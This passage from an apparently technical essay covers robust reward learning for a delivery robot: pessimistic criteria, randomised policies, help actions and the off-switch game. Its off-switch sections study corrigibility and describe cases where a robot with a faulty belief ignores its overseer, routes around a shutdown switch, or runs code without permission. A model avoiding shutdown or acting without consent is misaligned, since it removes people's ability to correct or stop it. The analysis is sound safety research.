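The same question of scope comes up when a system makes many separate decisions. In one task from Mohammedalamen and colleagues, a system that has learned to name digits sees pictures of clothes and can ask for help, which earns a small certain reward. They ran their most robust setting, 1-of-20, in two ways. When they optimised a single policy over all 10,000 clothing pictures together, it asked for help on 29% of them. When they optimised for one picture at a time, the system asked for help on 89%. For letters, the figures were 6% and 68%. The networks, k and N were the same in both runs, so only the scope of the worst case had changed.

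The researchers explain that in the one-at-a-time version the worst reward functions target a single picture, whereas in the other version they are the worst on average over all the pictures. For example, suppose there are two pictures and two networks. One network predicts that "3" is the right answer for picture A and wrong for picture B, and the other predicts the opposite. Answering "3" to both earns an average of 0.5 points per picture whichever network is right. This is more than the 0.25 for asking for help, so a worst-case policy for the pair guesses both times. But for each picture alone, one of the networks predicts that the guess earns nothing, so a worst-case policy for that picture asks for help.

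If the networks' mistakes cancel out over many pictures, the pooled policy's guessing is a good bet for somebody who cares only about the total. But people who judge a machine usually see one decision, often the one that affects them. A delivery company might be happy with a robot that damages one garden in a hundred and saves time everywhere else, but the owner of the damaged garden doesn't benefit from the time saved.

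We can't say how cautious a system is without specifying what its caution is averaged over. If a designer tests a robust policy on a large batch of unfamiliar cases and finds that it rarely asks for help, that result may reflect the batch more than the policy.

### What too much pessimism costs

In thought experiments, Brown and colleagues describe a car that never merges onto a busy highway, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot that avoids a pot of gold as it avoids lava. Brown and colleagues say that maximising CVaR alone makes sense in highly risk-sensitive fields such as driving and medicine. Yet they use the car example to argue that even in driving, a policy should give some weight to the average.

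Mohammedalamen and colleagues built a version of the digit task without an obviously safe action. Naming the digit a correctly earned a + 1 points, and naming it wrongly lost (a + 2)/9. When a picture gives no clue to the digit, every answer averages −0.1 points. But answering "9" can earn 10 or lose 1.22, while answering "0" can earn 1 or lose 0.22, so low numbers are the cautious choice. When shown pictures of clothing, the more robust policies picked lower numbers, though no one had told them these were safer.

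They then added a help action with a reward of 0.05 when help was available and -1.22 when it was not. On ordinary digits, which the networks knew well, a policy based on the average over the belief named 99% correctly. The 1-of-20 policy, optimised one picture at a time, named 84% correctly, asked for help on 10% and gave a wrong answer on about 5%. When help was not available, it named 89% correctly and got the other 11% wrong. The policy probably makes these errors because a wrong low number is penalised less than a wrong high one, so a very pessimistic policy sometimes gives a low answer to a picture of a high digit. A person would find it hard to see this as caution, because it looks as if the machine can't read the digits.

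Losses were larger in a test on simulated robot arms. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, trained arms from comparisons between pairs of movements, with a computer making the comparisons in place of a person. Their method uses ensembles to predict the reward, the movement of the arm and its surroundings, and the long-term value of each situation. During learning, the arm gets a bonus for movements on which the ensembles disagree, so that it explores. The researchers then tested what happened when they turned the bonus into a penalty after learning.

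| Task | Success rate, normal | Success rate, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing the button of a coffee machine | 86.2% | 51.0% |
| Opening a tap | 89.5% | 85.9% |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 36.4% | 6.4% |
| Opening a drawer | 77.7% | 30.8% |

Nabail and colleagues suspect that their uncertainty estimate is useful for deciding what to explore but doesn't reliably indicate risk. That is plausible, since uncertainty about an arm movement can be high even when the movement isn't dangerous. The penalty also covered all three kinds of uncertainty, so the drop is not due to reward uncertainty alone.

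There are several reasons not to read too much into the exact numbers. The standard errors with the penalty were 20 percentage points or more on three of the four tasks. The size of the penalty came from a procedure for tuning the exploration bonus, and nobody had tuned it for caution. The normal test used the trained policy directly, while the test with the penalty used a planner, so that difference may explain part of the drop. Nothing in these tasks could go badly wrong, so caution had no chance to help. Still, the test shows that flipping the sign of the exploration bonus is not enough to make an exploring robot safe.

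A method with the opposite emphasis shows why it is hard to score caution at all. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, shrinks the estimated value of an action when an ensemble or a set of simulated human raters disagree about it:

score = value / (1 + weighted uncertainty)

On a grid with three traps that give misleadingly high rewards, this method cut visits to the traps by 93.6% compared with a standard method. The average reward fell from about 166 to 1.23. Singha says the fall is intended, because most of the 166 came from the traps. But the real goal gives 10 points, so with an average of 1.23 the agent may often have failed to reach it. An agent that does very little would also visit few traps, so the number of trap visits can't show whether the agent avoids traps on its way to the goal.

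The formula also has a problem when rewards are mostly negative, because uncertainty makes a bad action look better. An action with a value of −10 scores −10 with no uncertainty, but −5 if its weighted uncertainty is 1. Singha proves that the score falls with uncertainty only for positive values. The delivery robot's returns are all negative, so this rule would steer it towards the actions with the most uncertain values.

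Pessimism can make a system do more. In the rubbish-collecting task of Javed and colleagues, the robot had to learn from three comparisons that it should pick up rubbish on white ground and stay off grey ground. White ground appeared in all the good recordings, so a method that planned on the average reward valued standing on it about as much as picking up rubbish, and collected only 1.6 pieces per episode. Many of the hypotheses penalised white ground, so the pessimistic robot could not rely on earning reward by standing there, and it collected 8.4 pieces. This is a good argument for keeping some pessimism, even if the best λ (0.8) was mild.

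### Do people weigh risk this way?

The standard model of choice under risk is expected utility, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. People depart from this model, and the best-known attempt to describe how is cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992.

It makes three changes. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Losses weigh more than gains of the same size. And people give too much weight to rare outcomes. For a gain or loss x, the subjective value with Tversky and Kahneman's typical figures is

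v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and −2.25 · (−x)^0.88 for losses

so a loss hurts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain pleases. One common formula for the weight of a probability p is

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ)

where a γ below 1 inflates small probabilities. The theory applies w to cumulative probabilities. The worst loss, with probability p₁, gets the weight w(p₁), the next worst gets w(p₁ + p₂) − w(p₁), and so on. For gains, the counting starts from the best outcome.

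CVaR fits the same scheme if outcomes are ranked from worst to best and w(p) = min(p/q, 1), so the two can be compared directly. The table uses q = 5% and γ = 0.61, one of Tversky and Kahneman's values.

| Chance of the worst outcome | Prospect theory | CVaR | BROIL with λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.9% | 2% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 7.9% | 20% | 2.9% |
| 5% | 14% | 100% | 14.5% |
| 50% | 45% | 100% | 55% |

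CVaR multiplies every small probability by the same factor, here 20. In prospect theory the factor is about 39 for a chance of one in a thousand, 8 for one in a hundred, 3 for one in twenty and slightly below 1 for an even chance. BROIL with λ at 0.9 matches people almost exactly at one in twenty, but it gives a one-in-a-thousand harm about a thirteenth of the weight that they do. A designer could tune a robot until people were satisfied with how it handled moderately unlikely harms, and they would still find it reckless about very rare ones. No value of q or λ fixes this, because the factor stays constant across small probabilities, while in prospect theory it keeps rising as the harm becomes rarer.

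People are also not always cautious. Someone might have to choose between a certain loss of 10 and an even chance of losing 20 or nothing. The average loss is the same, so any CVaR policy with q below 100% takes the certain loss. The formulas above value the certain loss at −17.1 and the gamble at −14.1, so a typical person gambles. If the delivery robot were already late, a person in its place might well take the risky shortcut that a pessimistic robot would refuse.

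In the ordinary case, though, prospect theory keeps the robot on the pavement, as a careful person would want. Compared with the courier's route, the shortcut offers +3, −6 or +8 with equal chances. Its average is +1.67, but its subjective value is about −1, so a person who thinks this way would avoid it. The value is negative almost entirely because of the dislike of losses. Without the factor of 2.25 on losses, it would be about +1, and the weighting of probabilities changes a chance of one in three very little.

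The comparison is limited because Tversky and Kahneman's figures come from gambles over money with known probabilities, whereas the robot is uncertain about what people want, and people tend to dislike unknown odds even more than known ones. Prospect theory also describes how people choose without claiming that they choose well. Someone who treats a one-in-a-thousand chance as one in 26 is not obviously a good guide to policy. But if the aim is a robot whose caution looks reasonable to people, the way they weigh risks is relevant evidence, even where it is biased.

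*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) tested what happens when a learning system gets this wrong. The researchers simulated a robot moving among pedestrians in corridors, doorways and open spaces. At each moment the robot had seven possible actions, such as slowing down or turning left. They ran each action 50 times to get a spread of outcomes, and recorded the robot's distance from pedestrians, how far pedestrians had to move aside, progress, smoothness and collisions.

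Simulated users then chose between pairs of actions. Some followed expected utility, some followed prospect theory with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, and some followed a stronger version in which losses count three times as much as gains. A simple learner assumed expected utility, while a more flexible one estimated the reward and the user's attitude to risk together. When the users followed expected utility, the simple learner chose better actions in new scenes, since the flexible one had to estimate extra parameters for no benefit. When the users followed prospect theory, the flexible learner kept improving with more data, while the simple one stayed at a higher error.

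The result is partly built in, because each learner did best on users who matched its own assumptions, but it still matters for robust methods. If the simpler learner mistakes users' dislike of risk for a heavier collision penalty, a designer who then plans with CVaR on top of that penalty counts the same dislike twice. A robot that people find absurdly timid may therefore have a sensible λ but a reward that already included the caution.

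### Whose attitude to risk

Brown and colleagues describe the degree of pessimism as a "user specific risk tolerance". Some earlier methods copy the demonstrator's attitude to risk, but Brown and colleagues deliberately do not. Those methods assume that the demonstrator is already careful, and they deal with chance events in the world, so it is not obvious how to adapt them to uncertainty about the reward. Brown and colleagues also want a policy that can be safer than the demonstrations. The courier illustrates the problem with copying, because the careful route could be due to the trolley just as easily as to a cautious temperament.

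The "user" may be several people with conflicting interests, though. The customer waiting for the parcel benefits when the robot takes risks, but the lawn's owner bears the harm from its mistakes. If they are the same person, that person's attitude to risk can set the level of pessimism. If not, the customer's tolerance for risk to somebody else's garden should not count for much. The same goes for the passenger of an autonomous car and the pedestrians around it. It seems fairest to let the people who would bear a harm decide how much weight it gets, and the people who would wait decide how much each minute of delay matters. λ alone cannot represent these separate judgments.

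Almost nobody has an opinion about λ, so one option is to show people the behaviour it produces instead of asking them to choose a value. The settings Javed and colleagues used produced a route straight through the grey ground, one that avoided some of it and one that went round it, and anyone can say which they would prefer. This works as long as the examples resemble the situations the robot will meet later.

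Another option is to estimate the person's attitude to risk from their choices between risky outcomes, as the flexible learner in the pedestrian study did. This requires questions with uncertain outcomes, and the person must be able to see how uncertain they are. The usual comparisons between two fixed video clips don't work because each clip's outcome is already certain. Real people may also answer less consistently than the simulated users did.

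A designer could also ask people how much delay they would accept to avoid a risk. Suppose a homeowner says that a ruined flower bed would be as bad as a delay of 100 minutes, and would accept a delay of up to 8 minutes to rule out a 1% chance of it. The homeowner is then weighting the harm at eight times its probability, which corresponds to CVaR over the worst eighth of the hypotheses. If the same person would accept up to 14 minutes to rule out a 5% chance, the factor is only 2.8 and the matching fraction is more than a third. Prospect theory predicts this pattern, but no single value of q fits both answers. The designer can either pick the value that fits the probabilities the robot is most likely to face, or replace CVaR with a weighting whose factor falls as the probability rises, as the homeowner's does.

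## Robust policies that act at random

The policy with the best worst case often chooses its actions at random, so a robot may act differently when it faces the same situation again, even after its designer has settled the reference point and the degree of pessimism. This happens even in a problem as small as the delivery robot's.

### One trip in seven

With three hypotheses, plain returns and a pure worst-case criterion, the robot takes the shortcut if it has to pick one route. The shortcut's worst return is −12. If the robot instead takes the long way with probability x and the shortcut otherwise, its expected return is −3 − 3x under H1, −12 + 6x under H2 and −10 − 8x under H3.

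At x = 0, the return is lowest under H2. Raising x increases the return under H2 and decreases it under H3, so the worst-case return is highest where the two returns are equal, at x = 1/7.

| | H1 | H2 | H3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long way | −6 | −6 | −18 | −18 |
| Shortcut | −3 | −12 | −10 | −12 |
| Long way with probability 1/7, otherwise shortcut | −3.43 | −11.14 | −11.14 | −11.14 |

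The mixture has an expected return of at least −11.14 whichever hypothesis is true. Neither route can offer that alone.

Acting at random helps because the opponent in the worst-case game knows the robot's probabilities but has to pick a hypothesis before the coin lands. H2 is the bad case for the shortcut and H3 is the bad case for the long way, and the opponent can't pick both. More generally, if a fixed policy has a single worst hypothesis and another policy does better under it, mixing in a little of the other policy always raises the worst case. This is why robust policies are so often random when the hypotheses disagree.

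The minimax argument also gives the opponent's weights, which are 0 on H1, 4/7 on H2 and 3/7 on H3. With these weights, the penalty is 13/7 for a paved cell and 52/7 for a red one, four times as much, so the two routes tie at −11.14. An ordinary planner with these penalties would be indifferent between the two routes and any mixture of them. The 1/7 mixture is the only one where the opponent gains nothing by shifting weight between H2 and H3.

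*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an even smaller example. A system repeatedly chooses between two actions. Under one reward function only the first action earns a point, and under the other only the second does. A system that always takes the same action might never earn a point, while one that chooses by a fair coin toss earns half a point per step on average under either function.

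This depends on the system never seeing its reward. If it did, it could toss the coin once, check whether it got the point, and take the right action from then on. Seeing the reward doesn't help, though, if the set of reward functions contains every blend of the two, because one blend gives half a point for either action and no policy can get more than that under it.

How much the robot randomises depends on the criterion. With CVaR, the delivery robot uses the 1/7 mixture as long as the designer averages over less than about the worst 58% of the hypotheses, and above that it takes the shortcut every time. If the robot assumes the worst penalty for each cell separately, a fixed route is enough. With minimax regret, the robot randomises more, taking the long way with probability 3/7, which lowers its largest regret from 6 to 3.43.

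### What the guarantee covers

The −11.14 guarantee is an average over the coin toss, but a person sees one delivery at a time. On any given trip the robot takes one route, and each route's worst case (−18 or −12) is below −11.14. If H3 is true, one trip in seven returns −18, which the fixed shortcut never does. For a homeowner who wants to know how badly today's delivery could go, the mixture is therefore worse than the fixed shortcut.

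People can hedge in the same way. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2023) discusses Raiffa's 1961 suggestion for betting on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with an unknown mix of two colours. Tossing a coin to choose the colour gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains. People may not do this because the idea doesn't occur to them, they have no coin, or they can't commit to the result.

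Commitment is a problem for the robot too. Suppose the coin picks the shortcut. The worst case is now −12, and planning to toss again would improve it to −11.14. The robot's criterion favours another toss after every result, so a robot that recalculated its plan each time would never leave the fork. To move on, it has to treat the first result as binding.

People also expect a safe machine to be predictable. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024), in *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty*, list practical reasons for avoiding random policies. A self-driving car that randomises may behave differently in identical situations, so pedestrians and other drivers struggle to anticipate it. Safety certification requires reproducible behaviour. In health care, choosing between treatments at random raises questions of liability and may be hard for people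 to accept. In industry, random behaviour makes debugging harder and can endanger workers who intervene manually. Grand-Clément adds that a random policy lets a random number generator make part of the decision, and asks how anyone would explain that to practitioners.

### Repairing machines at random

Brown and colleagues used BROIL on a standard test problem about a factory with many machines, and it produced a randomized policy. A machine passes through four ages, and at each age the system either replaces parts or does nothing. The cost of replacing parts follows a bell curve. The cost of doing nothing is low on average, but as the machine ages there is a growing chance that it is very high. Without using demonstrations, the researchers drew 2,000 reward functions from these distributions and set the CVaR level at 0.99, so that only the worst 1% counted.

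At λ = 1 the policy never repairs anything, because doing nothing gives a higher return on average. As λ falls, the policy begins to repair some of the time. At λ = 0 it repairs with some probability at the second and third ages, and always at the fourth. The more cautious policies had far fewer very bad outcomes and only slightly lower average returns.

Always repairing the oldest machines looks like ordinary caution, but repairing a middle-aged machine because of a random draw does not, especially if an identical machine next to it goes unrepaired. A factory with many machines doesn't need the draw, because a manager whose policy is to repair such machines with probability 0.3 can repair three in ten. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) similarly explains that when a planner can divide treatments among many cases, a treatment fraction between 0 and 1 means diversification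 rather than a random choice.

Randomness can also come from matching features rather than from hedging, as it did with two of the methods in the grid world. Suppose the courier crosses 6 paved cells and a new map offers paved routes of 5 and 8 cells. To match the courier's count on average, the robot must take the longer route a third of the time, although that route is worse under every hypothesis. A worst-case policy based on returns would never do this. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, one of the two methods, adds more randomness by choosing the most unpredictable policy that still matches the features.

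### Entropy bonuses and the hidden opponent

Many reinforcement learning systems act at random for reasons that seem unrelated to uncertain rewards. For example, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds the policy's entropy to the reward, which can make training easier. Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. For a policy that takes action a with probability π(a), it is −Σ π(a) log π(a), which is zero if the system always takes the same action.

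Eysenbach and Levine (2021) proved in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that the entropy bonus is equivalent to planning against an opponent who changes the rewards. As long as a policy gives every action some probability, its reward plus entropy equals its worst-case return over a set of reward functions similar to the original. The opponent may change the rewards more in places that the policy visits often, but the total change is limited.

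One of their examples has two actions with rewards 2 and 1. The policy that maximizes expected reward plus entropy takes them with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27. The opponent's worst reward for each action is the original reward minus log π(a), which is 2.31 for both. These rewards make the two actions equally good, as the weights 4/7 and 3/7 do for the delivery robot's routes.

However, 2.31 is more than the original reward for either action, so this opponent only raises rewards. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) fixed this problem in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* by penalising distance from a reference policy instead of rewarding entropy. With an even coin toss as the reference, the best policy still has probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, but the worst-case reward is now 1.62 for both actions. The opponent lowers the better action's reward by 0.38 and raises the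 worse one's by 0.62. With this correction, a stronger penalty also protects against a larger set of reward changes, whereas Eysenbach and Levine's version had suggested that it might protect against a smaller set.

Eysenbach and Levine trained policies on four simulated control tasks. Standard and maximum-entropy training both produced policies that did well on the original reward, but only the maximum-entropy policies did well on the opponent's. This is mostly a check on the theorem, because the opponent's reward is exactly what maximum-entropy training maximises. A test with a simulated robot that pushes a puck to a goal is better evidence, though it changed the surroundings rather than the reward. When they added an obstacle after training, the standard policy took its usual route and almost always hit it, while the maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes and often got round it.

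The entropy bonus makes a policy hedge in a way that does not depend on the belief, which can produce behaviour that is hard to defend. With the delivery robot's average returns for the two routes, the bonus makes it take the long way on 16% of trips, which is close to 1/7 by coincidence. If there is also a third route that returns −13 under every hypothesis, the worst-case robot never uses it, since it is worse than the other two under the opponent's blend. The entropy robot uses it on 0.8% of trips, because the bonus gives every action some probability. In a grid world built by Brekelmans and colleagues, an agent collects a reward next to water and loses points if it enters the water. Strong regularisation makes the agent hedge against an opponent that lowers the reward for moving to the goal and raises the reward for moving towards the water.

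### Randomness on purpose

GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, also object that entropy bonuses put weight on bad actions. They want variety, for example in a language model's answers, and get it from uncertainty about the reward. Their method, ROSA, draws a reward function from the belief about rewards, lets the system give several answers, and scores only the best one.

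Suppose two reward functions are equally likely and each accepts a different answer. A system that always gives the same answer is right half the time, however many tries it gets. If it instead picks one of the two answers at random on each try, with equal probability, it succeeds within two tries 75% of the time. If the reward functions have probabilities of 80% and 20%, the best policy with two tries gives their answers with those same probabilities. This policy never gives an answer that neither reward function accepts.

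In one experiment, the researchers trained a language model on mathematics with four reward functions, each of which accepted correct answers in a different length range. Ordinary training produced answers mostly between 400 and 1,600 characters long, while ROSA's answers covered all four ranges and were just as accurate. In another experiment, eight judges scored each answer, and only six, three or one of them had the right solution, depending on the setup. ROSA was more robust to the wrong judges than ordinary training, taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement.

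This doesn't show that randomising is better than pessimism for a robot. Scoring the best of several answers makes sense when someone can look at them all and choose one. With only one try, ROSA's score becomes the ordinary average and a fixed action is optimal. The delivery robot has one try per parcel, and a second crossing can't undo a bad first one.

### What a fixed policy gives up

The best defence of random policies is that some choices come up many times with little at stake each time. Over 700 deliveries, the robot would take the long way about 100 times, and its total return would be about −7,800 under both H2 and H3. A rota that sends every seventh delivery the long way gives exactly that total, and the neighbours can learn the pattern. The defence is much weaker for a choice that comes up once, or where good results elsewhere don't make up for one bad result, such as how to treat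 a single patient.

In those cases a designer can restrict the search to deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. The delivery robot would then take the shortcut every time, with a worst case of −12 instead of −11.14, so predictability lowers the guaranteed return by 0.86. The loss can be much bigger elsewhere. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the best random policy guarantees an expected reward of 1/2 and the best fixed one guarantees nothing.

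Deterministic policies are also harder to compute. Wu and colleagues study a model called "Lightning Does Not Strike Twice", in which at most a set number of rewards can turn out worse than expected. This is less pessimistic than assuming the worst at every step. When only the rewards are uncertain, an efficient algorithm finds the best random policy, but finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, even with two time periods and only one reward that can go wrong. For that small case, they give an efficient algorithm that guarantees nearly a fifth of the best possible worst-case reward. For the general problem, they prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of it, unless P = NP.

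Another remedy is to toss the coin once, when the robot is installed, and keep the chosen route permanently. The expected return before the toss is the same as for the mixture, and the robot is predictable afterwards. But a customer whose robot gets the long way loses the mixture's protection, because that robot's worst case is −18 on every trip. The arrangement suits the operator of a large fleet, who cares about the total return across all the robots.

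Neither remedy makes the robot keep off the red ground. A deterministic worst-case robot crosses it on every trip, whereas the random one stays on the pavement one time in seven, so a careful person might like the predictable robot even less. Measuring returns relative to the courier's solves both problems in this example. A mixture's worst case is then −6 times the probability of taking the shortcut, so the best probability is zero and the robot always takes the long way.

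## Stopping, and asking a person

A help action lets a robot hand the decision to a person, at a penalty, so it does not have to choose a route when every route seems risky. The delivery robot's help action is to phone the owner. Whether a robust policy uses it depends on the size of the penalty and on which hypotheses are in the belief.

### When the robot phones

Suppose the owner fetches the parcel after a call, so phoning returns −c under every hypothesis. A worst-case robot can already guarantee −11.14 by picking its route at random, so it phones only if c is below 11.14. It gains nothing by mixing calls with deliveries, because a call returns the same under every hypothesis. The worst case of a mixture is therefore a weighted average of the two guarantees, which can't exceed the better one.

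Other robots have other limits:

| Robot | Phones if the call costs less than |
|---|---|
| Maximises the average return | 8.33 |
| Maximises the worst case | 11.14 |
| Assumes the worst penalty for each cell separately | 16 |
| Maximises the worst case, with H2 deleted | 10 |
| Maximises the worst case relative to the courier | 6 |

Pessimism makes the robot willing to pay more for help, as one would hope. But at a price of 11, the worst-case robot phones if its belief includes H2 and otherwise drives over the red ground, although the ground is the same in both cases. The robot that compares itself with the courier treats its familiar route as harmless, so it phones only if a call costs less than the long way under H1 or H2.

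The missing hypothesis matters even more if the owner gives advice and the robot then makes the delivery. Suppose the call loses k points and the owner names the better route, which is the shortcut under H1 and H3 and the long way under H2. The returns are then −3, −6 and −10, less k. A robot that has to pick one option phones if k is below 2, whether it maximises the average or the worst case. Without H2, the robot suspects no harm and expects the owner to recommend the shortcut under every remaining hypothesis. The answer cannot change what it does, so it will not phone if k is above zero, even if it maximises the worst case.

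### Learning what help is worth

In this example, the effect of a call on the robot's reward is known in advance, but the systems that Mohammedalamen and colleagues tested had to learn it. In their digit task, where asking for help earned 0.25, a single network that picked the action with the highest predicted reward asked for help with fewer than 2% of clothing pictures, compared with 29% or 89% for the most robust policy.

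They then changed the reward for help to 0.1 and to 0.5. On clothing and letters, the cautious policies asked less often at 0.1 and almost always at 0.5, and the more robust policies still asked more than the less robust ones. At 0.1, asking earns the same on average as guessing a digit blindly, which is right one time in ten.

The price of help also affected ordinary digits, which the networks knew well. These are the results for the most robust policy, optimised one picture at a time:

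| Reward for help | Right answers | Requests for help | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.25 | 96.9% | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 92.4% | 7.6% | 0.0% |

The researchers write that accuracy improved as the reward for asking for help rose. That is true of the pictures the policy answered itself, but it answered fewer of them as the reward rose. For one milder policy, the reported percentages add up to more than 100, so the decimals may not be reliable. A designer who sets this reward is deciding how many needless questions people should answer to prevent one mistake.

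In the version where help was sometimes unavailable, an extra input told the system whether it could ask, and asking when it couldn't carried the same penalty as the worst wrong answer. On clothing and letters, the robust policies asked often when help was available. When it wasn't, they never asked and chose low digits, the cautious answer in that task. But the input was always accurate, and a robot on a pavement may not know whether anyone is available to help.

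### The off-switch game

A robot that maximises average reward ignores its uncertainty about the reward if it can never learn more about the reward. An off switch changes this, because a person who presses it reveals something about what they want.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what a possible action is worth to them. The robot can act at once without consulting the person, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

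Suppose the action is worth +2 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 on average. A person who always decides correctly allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 2 − 0.4 × e × 2 = 1.2 − 2e

The robot therefore waits if e is below 0.4. If it is 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 1.8 and waiting is worth 1.9 − 2e, so it waits only if e is below 0.05. In both cases, it waits only if it expects the person to be less likely to make a mistake than it is.

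Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a perfectly rational person, waiting is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. A robot that is certain of the action's value waits only if the person is perfectly rational. The researchers do not think this is always a fault. An autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not give the toddler an off switch.

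The Off-Switch Game models an imperfect person as allowing an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. If β is 2, the person allows an action worth −2 about 27% of the time but an action worth −20 almost never. This is optimistic for many real cases, because people make large mistakes when they can't see what is at stake. An owner who doesn't know that the red ground is wet cement may well tell the robot to go ahead.

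If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² · E[slope] − |μ| · P(correction)

The slope measures how much more likely the person is to allow the action as its value rises, and P(correction) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot therefore defers more when it is more uncertain and when the person's choices follow the action's value more closely.

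In the researchers' calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding more uncertainty made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports the case for some uncertainty by proving that, with an imperfectly rational person, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

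### A pessimistic robot switches itself off

These results assume a robot that maximises the average. A robot that maximises the worst case compares −2 for acting, −2e for waiting and 0 for switching off. It therefore switches itself off unless the person never errs (e = 0), in which case waiting is equally good.

Milder pessimism can make a robot more willing to defer. The table shows the robot that is 95% sure the action is good, with CVaR taken over different fractions of its belief:

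| Part of the belief that counts | Weight on "harmful" | Waits if e is below | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 5% | 0.05 | Acts |
| Worst fifth | 25% | 0.25 | Acts |
| Worst tenth | 50% | 0.5 | Acts or switches off (a tie) |
| Worst 6% | 83% | 0.17 | Switches off |
| Worst 5% or less | 100% | 0 | Switches off |

A confident robot that maximises expected reward overrides anyone who is wrong more than one time in twenty. If it counts only the worst tenth of its belief distribution, it listens to anyone who is right more than half the time. If it is slightly more pessimistic, it switches itself off without listening to the person. Minimax regret also makes the robot wait for anyone who is wrong less than half the time, whatever probabilities it gives to the hypotheses, because switching off would lose the benefit of the action if the action is good.

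The game treats switching off as harmless, which is not always true. If the parcel contains medicine, a robot that parks and turns itself off may do more harm than one that drives over a lawn.

### A robot with the wrong belief

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot works for a person whose reward it has to infer. Carey (2017) objected in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the argument for deference assumes the robot considers the true reward possible. If a programming error makes the robot rule out the true reward, it may ignore the person.

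In Carey's example, going ahead is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and an alternative is worth 1. The person knows which case applies. One time in ten, a sign error in the robot's reward function makes it value going ahead at either 2 or 54, so it goes ahead whatever the person says. The loss of 50 occurs in 5% of all cases and takes 2.5 off the average. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative and the person would be better off without the robot. An off switch does not help, because the faulty robot still calculates that going ahead is best.

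Carey did not consider pessimism, but it doesn't help either. Under the faulty function, going ahead returns 2 or 54 and the alternative returns 1, so going ahead is better under both hypotheses.

Carey then considered a robot that is hard-coded to shut down when told to. This restores a positive average of 0.9, because the person can steer a working robot to the alternative and shut down a faulty one. But the faulty robot avoids the point where the switch works if there is a way around it. Rewarding the robot for shutting down is no better. If the reward is large, a working robot shuts down too. If the reward equals what the robot would have received by continuing, the result depends on whether avoiding the switch slightly lowers or raises the robot's total reward.

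Carey concludes that safety should not depend on the robot's whole belief being right, but on something smaller, such as one verified module that makes the system stop. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function of the usual kind can meet five standard criteria for accepting correction in every environment of a certain class. It proposes separate safety rewards that take priority over the task. Robust policies also seem to need a safeguard that doesn't depend on the whole belief being right. Uncertainty gives a robot a reason not to work around its off switch, but if the switch works only when the robot's belief is right, it is least reliable when the belief is wrong, which is when people need it most.

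### When the person knows less than the robot

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption and found that even a robot helping a perfectly rational person may do best by not asking.

In one of their examples, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant has code that suits only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code is worth:

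| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person can decide only from the computer's version. The code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so the person refuses, and +2 on average on version 2.0, so the person agrees. The average over all four cases is 1. If the assistant instead runs the older code without asking and waits only when it has the newer code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

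This is the best they can do by the shared measure. But the person sees an assistant that sometimes runs code without permission, and the code then fails in one case in four. Many people would call that unsafe, and they would probably still object after seeing the table.

Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can defer less to a person who is better informed, and that letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can also reduce deference. If the assistant could tell the person everything it had observed, it could always leave the decision to them. This favours help actions that explain the situation over those that only ask for permission, although the model assumes that asking carries no penalty and happens only once.

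### Choosing the question

A robot that can ask only a few questions should choose them well. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that shows a designer a few reward functions and asks which would lead to the best behaviour. In its example, Alice designs a flight-booking assistant but forgets to penalise overnight flights because the assistant never chose one in training. The method asks her to choose between a reward function that books a $6 overnight flight and one that books an $8 daytime flight. Neither is her ideal flight, but her answer reveals how much she dislikes flying overnight.

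The method picks the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the true reward were known. The second term stops it from choosing questions that people answer erratically.

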